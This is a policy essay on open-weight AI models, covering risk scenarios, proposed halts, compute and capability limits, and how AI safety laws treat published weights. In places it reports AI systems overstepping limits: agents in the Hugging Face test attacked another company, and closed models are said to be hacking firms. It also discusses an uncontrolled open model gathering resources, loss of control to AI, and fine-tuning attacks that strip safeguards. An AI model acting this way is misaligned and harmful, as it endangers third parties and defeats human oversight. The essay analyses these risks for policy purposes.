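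The next advance might work differently, and nobody has tested it yet. But if it were published, the leading developers could use it too, with far more computing power. A small group might therefore suddenly have a dangerous model, but would be unlikely to overtake the leaders. The harm that model could do would depend on whether the leaders' models were by then much stronger and whether anyone was using them for defence.

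### An open developer in the lead

The distinction between the two sources of danger disappears if a company that publishes its weights also trains the most capable model in the world. The company could lose control of the model internally, as any leading developer could. Even if it kept control, it could then give everyone else the same model by publishing the weights.

Open models have come close to matching the leading models only in particular skills. Axios, for example, describes GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. Copying the leaders, through distillation or other means, can bring other developers closer to them, but it does little to help those developers discover anything the leaders have not yet found.

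An open developer could still get ahead if it made an important discovery or if the closed developers stopped, and it might then decide not to publish. Z.ai has already held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of danger, though only for two weeks. During that time it had a model that few outsiders could use, just as a closed developer does. Any rules for the internal use of powerful models would need to cover open developers too, because they can use a model for research before anyone else has it.

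This case could lead to any of the outcomes in the centralised-developer scenario, so it could clearly threaten humanity's survival. Publishing the model would add the dangers of wide access to a system that nobody else could match or contain.

### Which cases need the leaders to be slow?

Someone who expects very fast progress at the leading developers may still dismiss most of these cases. They would expect those developers either to cause a catastrophe before open models can, or to soon have systems strong enough to deal with open models. The table starts with the cases that depend least on that view being wrong.

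| Case | Need for slow progress at the leading developers | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Small, because open models already have some of the skill | Disaster |
| Disease | Moderate, because open models may need to improve and the attacker needs time in a laboratory | Disaster, or extinction with much stronger models |
| Hostile state | Considerable, because a weapons programme probably takes years | Disaster, possibly a threat to survival |
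| Uncontrolled open model | Large, because it must gather resources before anything stronger hunts it down | Disaster, or a threat to survival with much stronger models |
| Cheap advance | Large, because the leaders can use the same technique with more computing | Threat to survival if the advance is big enough |
| Open developer in the lead | Almost total, unless the open developer makes the decisive discovery itself | Threat to survival |

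The ranking of the middle cases is a matter of judgement. For example, a state with an advanced weapons programme might need only a few months of help. A cheap advance could also come soon, before the leading developers had pulled far ahead.

Humanity would survive most of the cases that could happen soonest, though this is uncertain for disease. The cases that most clearly threaten survival require open models to become much stronger while humans control no still stronger AI that could stop them. Fast progress makes this situation less likely, but it also brings forward the disaster that people fear from the leading developers. Dickson points out that a slowdown might reduce the danger inside the laboratories while increasing the danger from biological weapons and drones, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligent "policeman".

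## Would a halt on frontier AI have to cover open models?

Many people who fear the leading developers want them to stop or slow down. But much of the case for ignoring open models rests on the leaders being far ahead, and a halt would let open models catch up. Whether that matters depends on whether the halt binds a few named companies, caps the computing power anyone may use for training, or sets a level of capability that nobody may build or publish.

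### After the leaders stop

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI stop training at today's level, while open models are four months behind and keep improving at their usual pace. Open models would match the leaders' current products in about four months, and might need up to a year to match the models the companies use internally. This kind of halt would not stop open developers from going further after that, and the most capable model in the world could be one that anyone can download.

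If the leading developers only slowed down, open models would still catch up, but later. If the leaders move at a fraction s of the ordinary pace while open developers keep to that pace, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months. A four-month lead would last eight months if the leaders went at half speed, and sixteen months at three-quarters speed.

Open developers would probably catch up with the frozen models faster than they could move beyond them, because after catching up they would have nobody left to copy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch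 up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. They also say it is unclear how long it would take a developer to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes, so a halt by American companies would not cover their developers.

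Losing the lead also harms safety. *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers a future in which closed models are trustworthy and open ones are dangerous. It offers the reassurance that the closed models would have about six months to warn people and prepare. After a halt, that time would run out and not be renewed. The leaders could still use their existing models for defence, with far more computing power than most attackers have, but those models would no longer be better than the attackers' own.

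A halt might also freeze AI at a level that is not safe for everyone to have. If Anthropic stopped at Claude Mythos 5.2, which it sells mainly to verified organisations, an open model of similar ability might be available to everyone within a year. Gold's proposal for compulsory publication would remove even that delay for models on general sale.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* was published in July 2026 and, according to Willison, signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not propose that a few companies stop on their own. They want society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune (2026) calls the letter careful and slightly vague, and quotes the signatories' complaint that the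 world cannot yet deliberately pace "frontier-wide progress".

Neither that complaint nor the request mentions published weights. But any effort to control the pace of all frontier development would soon have to include open developers, because they would reach the frontier within months of the leaders stopping. The letter's supporters could agree on this and still disagree about whether a developer should be allowed to publish a model it was allowed to train.

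### A limit on computing

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would apply to both open and closed developers. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the agreement would have prohibited both.

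The idea of a halt is older than the current dispute over open weights. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the treaties that limit nuclear and chemical weapons.

To enforce the limit, inspectors would find and monitor AI chips. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size, running at typical speeds, would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. Open developers would therefore have to stop training models as large as today's, even without a separate rule against publishing weights.

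The limit would do much less about weights that are already public. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, which fall well below the limit on clusters. Fine-tuning also takes little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the longest fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. Monitoring would begin at about 800 times that amount. The same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would still use less than a fifth of the monitoring threshold, if inspectors counted only the new training.

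A commenter under *It Is Untenable* compares large training runs to enriching uranium, which countries can police because most of the methods are hard to hide. The commenter calls preventing cheap fine-tunes by random researchers "a much stickier situation".

Scher and colleagues say that if someone has already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Their agreement concentrates on preventing training, and they say controls on running models would need to be more invasive. Inspectors would at least know which data centres to visit if the model were closed, but they might have to check every computer powerful enough to run an open one. A compute limit can therefore leave publication unrestricted only if it begins before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous to run.

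Better methods would also gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run at the limit after t years would achieve what takes 3^t × 10^24 FLOP today. Without breaking the limit, developers could match DeepSeek-R1 after about fifteen months, and a model trained with a hundred times the permitted computing after a little over four years. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

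For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances general AI. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They would also interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which Scher and colleagues consider feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research. These rules would severely affect open developers even if they could still freely publish weights, because many also publish their methods. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but think the limit would eventually fail without these restrictions.

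### Public methods and private weights

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, disagrees with MIRI about research. Its new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China make what Rodriguez and Cox describe as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies in several countries keep building more capable models, but slowly.

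Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This would exempt developers from having to publish their weights but would not forbid them to do so. He also says that the plan mostly regulates what people can do with giant computing clusters, and that the ideas themselves would be public.

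Plan A would therefore give open developers the leaders' methods while limiting the computing anyone could use to apply them. This works only if the methods are not enough to build dangerous AI without a lot of computing. One critic fears that researchers who can communicate freely will find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A participant in the same debate answers that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing. If that is right, limiting computing also slows the discovery of better methods. But the remaining 10% could still matter over ten years, particularly if it included a way to improve weights that people already had.

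The plan does prepare for more powerful home computers. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, the plan might require action if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double. Governments could then cap production and let companies trade permits, or have consumer chips redesigned so that nobody could train AI on them. If engineers can separate fine-tuning from running a model, the redesigned chips might prevent only fine-tuning, so people could still run an open model that was already dangerous.

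Kokotajlo's priorities help explain this emphasis. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he listed the problems the plan is meant to solve in this order: loss of control, concentration of power, a third world war, jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. Someone with these priorities has good reason to publish methods, because more people can then watch the leading developers, and less reason to worry that publishing also helps weaker ones.

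He also had a possible regret, that hardly anything important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation is a more realistic first step and would make the deal more likely. But until China agreed, such regulation would have the same weakness as a halt by a few companies, because Chinese developers could continue.

### A limit on capability

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that they had not yet released the full text. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention open weights or research, but its definition of superintelligence would matter a great deal to open developers.

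The ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that "can easily be modified" to do so. Anyone can modify an open model, and many people will try, whereas only the developer, or someone it allows, can modify a closed one. The ban could therefore cover an open model but not a closed one with the same abilities on release, because outsiders might find an easy way to raise the open model to human level. The threshold is also lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, since a model would only have to match people. Kokotajlo, for example, uses the word for AI that is better than the best people at everything, as well as faster and cheaper.

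Nobody could "develop or deploy" such a system. The summary does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether publishing weights would count. An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, expressly counted the release of an open-source system as deployment, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The ambiguity might not matter for a model above the threshold, because developing it would already be illegal. It would matter during the temporary pause, when a company might want to publish a weaker model it had finished earlier.

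A new federal agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. These powers suit a model that stays in a company's data centre. The agency could order a developer to delete its own copy of an open model, but anyone who had downloaded the model would still have theirs. To make the ban effective, the agency would have to test how far a model could be modified before allowing its weights to become public, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, someone might invent a better way to modify the model a year later.

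A capability limit places the heaviest demands on open developers, although Sanders and Casar aim their criticism at the leading companies. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office describes their bill as one against "AI oligarchs". Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets people publish any model they like, whatever the government learns about it. He is discussing a different bill, but the point applies to any capability limit, because a company could avoid a limit that exempted open models by publishing its weights.

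The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence abroad. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, and Scher and colleagues rely on chip controls for countries that refuse to join their agreement.

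### More time for weaker models

danielms writes that stopping frontier development "does not require banning open weight models", and cites the Sanders and Casar bill as an example of the regulation that is needed. The claim is right under a compute limit that covers every large developer. Open developers would have to stop large training runs, but they could go on publishing and improving smaller models.

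If only the leading companies stop, the claim holds for a few months. danielms relies partly on the leaders' internal models being far ahead of open ones, and probably pulling further ahead, but a halt by the leaders would let open models catch up. Limited computing power would still hold back most users, but not necessarily Meta or Alibaba, which publish weights and own large data centres. Governments would have to extend the halt to training by such companies, though they could still leave the publication of weights unrestricted.

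Under a capability limit, the claim holds only for open models that nobody can easily modify to cross the limit. Sanders and Casar's bill, as worded, might well prohibit some open models, so it is an awkward example for someone who wants to leave open models alone.

Andrew Dickson objects that weaker models could do harm in the meantime. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the public gets superintelligent AI in mid-2028, and he asks how the world is supposed to avoid engineered viruses before then. A longer slowdown would leave more time for such an attack under all three kinds of halt, because each leaves existing open models in circulation. The risk is most serious if only the leading developers stop, since open models would then keep improving. A compute limit would slow that improvement, and a capability limit would stop it at a set level. But if that level were human-level performance across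 many tasks, the limit might still allow a model that was extremely good at biology and mediocre at everything else.

If open models caused a 1% chance of a disastrous epidemic each year, the chance over a ten-year delay, as in Plan A, would be almost 10%. If better defences against disease cut the annual risk by a third each year, the total would be about 3%. The 1% and the one-third reduction are invented, but they show why governments' use of a halt matters as much as its length.

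Waiting longer for Dickson's superintelligent "policeman" is a drawback only if the superintelligence would be obedient. MIRI's researchers expect that it probably would not be, so they think the delay would postpone the main danger. They think humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI tools, but not the loss of control to an AI capable of permanently disempowering it. On their view, a halt is worth a somewhat greater risk of an epidemic, and Dickson's argument is a reason to add a rule on publication that sets a lower limit for dangerous biological skills than for general ability. Dickson does not support regulating open models today. He wants people to use the time before the risks become extreme to look for alternatives.

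## How have AI safety laws treated open models?

Most AI safety laws impose duties on whoever trains a model above a threshold set in computing power, money or ability. An open developer can perform some of these duties, such as testing a model before release, as easily as a closed one. Other duties, such as switching the model off, become impossible once strangers have copies. A law that imposes such a duty can therefore rule out publishing a model without mentioning publication.

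### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Several AI safety organisations drew up their own plans. In January 2024 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn reviewed some of these plans in an essay carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites (2024). Defenders of these organisations often said that almost nobody wanted to ban the open models already in use, only a few future ones, but 1a3orn called this false.

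One of the plans, from the research and advocacy nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed special rules for "powerful" systems. That might mean any model that took 10^23 operations (FLOP) to train, had 80 billion parameters, or scored over 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. 1a3orn claims this definition would have covered Meta's Llama 2, which is true of the largest version. Meta trained that version, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that is 8.4 × 10^23 operations, about eight times the proposed compute threshold. The smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, would have fallen just below that threshold.

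The Center for AI Policy, a separate lobbying group, first proposed rules under which a new agency would have regulated Llama 2. It later told an interviewer that it would ban open release only for models trained with more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP or scoring above 85% on MMLU. Those limits would have allowed Llama 2 but not Falcon 180B, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and which an institute in the United Arab Emirates had already published. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, would have exceeded the MMLU limit. The Future Society, a think tank, started its middle category at 10^23 FLOP and wanted providers to be able to retract models they had already deployed, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights.

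The charge is therefore broadly right, though the evidence is stronger for some groups than for others. The Center for AI Policy spoke of a ban, while 1a3orn inferred one from the burden of the requirements in the case of the Center for AI Safety. 1a3orn also considers what the rules would have done if they had been in force earlier, which is different from saying that the groups asked governments to confiscate models people already had. The Center for AI Policy had raised its threshold by the time 1a3orn wrote, so at least one group had responded to criticism.

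With hindsight, the thresholds were too low. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities, called on the government to prevent the release of Llama 2. He thought the model was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. No damage on that scale has come to light. The groups could reply that nobody knew in 2023 where the danger would begin, and that a threshold can be raised. But the Center for AI Safety planned to adjust its threshold as algorithms improved, which, as 1a3orn points out, would have meant lowering it.

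### What California's SB 1047 asked of an open developer

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its most important co-sponsor was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covers models that take more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. That computing threshold is a thousand times the one in the Center for AI Safety's earlier proposal. Meta published Llama 3.1 while legislators were debating the bill. The largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the threshold, so the dispute was about the next generation of open models.

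A developer above the threshold would have had to secure the model against theft during training, write a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down promptly. It would also have had to give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued, and fines could have reached 10% of the cost of training the model.

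Meta would have found it no harder than OpenAI to secure the weights and write a plan, but much harder to give the assurance, which also covered modified copies. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill counted a model as hazardous even if the dangerous ability would appear only after someone fine-tuned it. Meta would therefore have had to vouch for models that other people had modified.

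The early version also measured marginal risk strictly, by whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to any covered model. A developer therefore could not excuse a new release by pointing to an equally dangerous covered model someone else had already published. This would have stopped small increases in danger from adding up.

Understanding AI compares the duty to asking truck manufacturers to certify that nobody will turn their vehicles into bombs. A future Llama might help someone commit a cyberattack costing $500 million and also help thousands of companies prevent such attacks. It was unclear whether a court would let Meta weigh the benefits against the harm. Company lawyers tend to be cautious about unclear laws with large penalties, so the safest advice would have been not to release the model.

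Supporters of SB 1047 denied that it banned anything. Safe Secure AI's *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* says a developer could still open-source a covered model after testing it and reasonably judging it safe. OpenAI's later attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous shows roughly what such a test could involve. A developer could not release a model that became dangerous in such a test. Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that anyone the bill stopped should have been stopped.

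I think both sides described the bill fairly, but they had different models in mind.

 Supporters were thinking of a model that could help kill thousands of people, and critics of one about as risky as ordinary software.

### The amendments

Wiener changed the bill several times to meet objections. Critics had feared that developers would have to be able to shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. The later text limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controls, so Meta would have had to be able to stop its own copies but not anyone else's. This removed the one requirement that no open developer could meet, but it also meant that the duty would offer no protection against a published model that was causing harm.

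Under another amendment, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would count as the developer of a new model and be responsible for it. Anyone whose modifications fell below that threshold would have no duties as a developer. Zvi stresses in *Guide to SB 1047* how few people this left with any duties.

This protected start-ups and academics who build on open models, but it did little for the companies that publish them. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, notes that copies fine-tuned with less computing than the threshold still counted as derivatives of the original, and the original developer could not release a model if its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. Responsibility would have passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if they used almost 80% as much computing as went into the largest Llama 3.1. The longest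 fine-tuning attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about one 2.5-millionth of that threshold. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for practically every copy stripped of its safeguards.

The standard of proof became easier to meet. The California Legislature's tracked changes show that "provide reasonable assurance" replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. By August the duty was to take reasonable care, and it covered harms that a developer had caused or materially enabled. A judge might well have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model. An open developer could then have argued that rival models offered the same help, a defence that the early test had ruled out.

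Wiener also gave up a clause that would have covered any model performing as well as a 2024 model trained on 10^26 operations. As algorithms improved, that clause would have applied to smaller and cheaper models, many of them open. He replaced it with the $100 million minimum, which regulators could not change. Understanding AI said the minimum might eventually leave the law with nothing to regulate if companies learned to train frontier models for less.

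One change to the bill mattered more for the dangers inside a laboratory. Foley & Lardner observed that the July version restricted commercial and public use but did not mention private use, leaving it unclear how the rule applied to models a company kept in-house. A version of the bill from the California Legislature also restricts the developer's own use of a risky model for anything other than training or evaluating it. That rule would have applied to a company using an unreleased model to speed up its research, though the company could still have worked on training the model itself.

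### Did open source defeat the bill?

The bill passed the state Senate 32 to 1 in May 2024. It passed the Assembly 49 to 15 in August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Objections about open models were prominent in the campaign against Wiener's bill. At an event held by the start-up investor Y Combinator in July, Wiener told a sceptical audience that he supported open source. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng answered that he would struggle to know how to comply. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, praised open-weight models at the same event for helping small companies compete. Start-ups that could not afford to train their own models had good reason to worry about losing access to Meta's, and they were more sympathetic opponents of the bill than Meta was.

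But opposition to the California bill did not follow the division between open and closed developers. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI, which was not publishing its leading models, among the opponents. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company, xAI, had published the weights of its Grok-1 model in March 2024. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. Most of the industry's objections would have applied to closed models too.

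Newsom's stated reasons for his veto were different again, and neither concerned published weights. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) criticises the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which Newsom thought could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds his complaint that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. His argument implies that the law should cover smaller models too, which would have been worse for open developers.

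Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later casts some doubt on this explanation, because that law has the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 53 left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and developers' responsibility for modified copies. Two of those three provisions had particularly worried open developers, but the whole industry disliked the legal exposure they created. The open-source issue probably helped to defeat SB 1047 by widening the coalition against it and giving that coalition a better public argument. The record does not show that the bill would have become law if it had exempted open models.

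### Europe's partial exemption and Washington's decision to wait

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the only major law of the period with an explicit exemption for open models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A provider is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify for the exemption.

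The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public. Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that much compute, though still well under California's threshold. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss were below the Act's threshold.

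Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. It is then responsible only for its own changes. This threshold resembles the one for fine-tuning in SB 1047, but it rises with the computing used for the original model. The Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous model and can fine one that refuses. Recalling an open model could stop further official downloads but would not retrieve copies that people already have.

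The American federal government put off deciding whether to restrict open models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study models with widely available weights. The NTIA's report of July 2024 recommended no immediate restrictions, because the agency thought there was too little evidence either to justify them or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the marginal risks of open models, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and be ready to act.

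The NTIA's advice left open releases unrestricted. Because nobody can recall published weights, that advice depended on tests that could predict, before a model's release, how people would use it.

### Transparency laws in California and New York

SB 53 requires developers to explain their safety practices, not to prove that a model is safe. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

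An open developer can do all of this. The law counts offering a model for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so publishing weights requires the same report as opening a paid service. The duty to protect weights from theft covers only unreleased ones, so developers don't have to guard a file that anyone can download. This even treatment also means that California cannot use SB 53 to stop a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous. A developer that says in its framework that it will publish such a model has complied, provided it tells the truth.

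New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have revived the problem of modified copies for open developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53, though with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

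These laws are more useful to people who fear the leading developers than to people who fear misuse. A government can learn something about unreleased models from reports on their internal use, but it can no longer control the risks described in reports on published models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal version of these laws on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in a House committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10^26 operations and adds duties as companies grow. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge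 whether its precautions are adequate.

The bill has no exemption for open weights. It gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that first sold a model as a service and later published it might have to assess and report on it twice. Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This answers the truck objection to SB 1047, because an open developer could count its model's benefits. The bill keeps one strict feature of the early SB 1047, under which dangerous information is not excluded merely because another AI model already provides it.

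The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. An order would normally cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. That last group might include a hosting site, but probably not a stranger running a downloaded copy alone.

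The order would therefore have to come before the weights are published to be much use against an open model. But the developer need not publish its safety report until the day it deploys the model. Officials would get earlier warning about the largest companies' models, because those companies' outside assessors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. A smaller developer could release the weights before any official had read its report.

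According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would override closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could no longer require developers to get an outside assessor's approval before releasing a model. Open developers would benefit from a single set of rules. Zvi objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that the states could not step in if the federal official in charge had no interest in enforcing those rules.

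### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on the same day. The bill would require companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists support from several groups that campaign on AI risk, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation.

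The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it operates a system that cost over $100 million in computing, offers it through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Publishing weights for download does not seem to meet this description. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open model could be covered, but it would have to switch off only its own service.

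The exemption reflects both what is possible and what the sponsors fear. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress should act because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Someone who expects a catastrophe to start at a leading developer might therefore welcome the bill.

As written, though, the bill covers that danger poorly. A model that a company keeps for its own research falls outside the definition because it earns no revenue from customers and isn't offered to anyone. Zvi notes that even a new product would not be covered at first, since the revenue test is based on the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack, which Lieu's office cites as a reason for the bill, began in a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test when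 the agents attacked another company, but Congress could easily make this explicit.

| Law or proposal | Main threshold | What it means for an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals of 2023 | 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a test score | Banned or in practice impossible above the threshold |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Allowed after testing, but in practice impossible if modified copies would be too dangerous |
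| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk | Partly exempt below the threshold, treated equally above it |
| NTIA report | None yet | No restriction, with monitoring |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Treated equally |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | 10^26 FLOP | Treated equally, unless an emergency order stops the release |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | $100 million in computing and $500 million in revenue | Exempt, unless a large company hosts the model |

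### The Mowshowitz dilemma

Zvi argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic risks, and this argument applies to all these disputes. He adds that people who demand unrestricted publication therefore call a bill an attack on open source even when all its real burdens fall on closed developers.

The two demands are hard to reconcile if both are absolute. Suppose a model, once published, would let a small group cause a lethal epidemic. If the government may not prevent its publication, the group can download it, and no reporting requirement changes that. Laws have avoided this conflict so far mainly because legislators set their thresholds above the open models of the day or asked only for information.

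Weaker versions of the demands are compatible. A law could permit nearly every open release and forbid only those that fail a specific test, such as one for whether the model helps people make biological weapons. This would protect most of what open developers value and prevent some of the worst misuse, but guarantee neither. SB 1047 attempted something like this, and much of the argument about it was over how a developer could know in advance whether a model's release would be permitted.

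The dilemma also doesn't apply to a law with narrower aims. A legislator who mainly fears the leading developers can regulate how they use unreleased models without restricting publication. SB 53 does this modestly through its internal-use reports, and the FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the government suspend internal use. Such rules would not stop a terrorist with an open model, but they could still address the danger from the leading developers. They would have to cover open developers' unreleased models as well.

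### Who can move the threshold?

Even when a bill exempts open developers, they can object that a regulator could later change the exemption, after they have built their businesses around publishing their models. Zvi reports that one of the first reactions to the FRONTIER Act was that it would not kill open source, but "the regulator could move the thresholds".

The reply, as stated, is wrong about that bill. The responsible official could only raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, which would exempt more developers from the rules. But the official would also write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and could make them hard for open developers to meet. Congress could lower the thresholds by passing another law.

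The worry is better founded when officials can change a law's scope. The Senate's version of SB 1047 let officials change the computing threshold, so Wiener added a dollar minimum they could not alter. The European Commission can adjust its 10^25 threshold as technology changes. The AI Kill Switch Act would tell Homeland Security to update its definitions every year and to consider how a model's weights "are made available". A future secretary might use that power to include published models, whose developers could not comply with a shutdown order. Zvi answers that a government that wants to restrict open models already has other means. The 2026 proposals to restrict Chinese models suggest he is right, but an extra power can still make a restriction quicker to impose and harder to challenge in court.

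Fixing the threshold in law has a drawback too. If algorithms improve as fast as Scher and colleagues assume, then in a little over two years a developer could match a model at the 10^26 threshold with a tenth of the computing. A threshold that can only rise would not cover that new model, whether open or closed. Legislators could reduce this problem, while still limiting officials' discretion, by requiring a published test result and a vote of Congress before any threshold was lowered. That process would be slow, and an open developer might release the model before Congress voted.

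## Who wants to restrict open models in 2026, and who defends them?

In 2026 the American officials who wanted to restrict open-weight models were mostly worried about Chinese ones. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department reportedly drafted rules to keep Chinese open models out of American supply chains. Advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked the rules, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. A year later, White House staff changes and a new Chinese model revived the idea.

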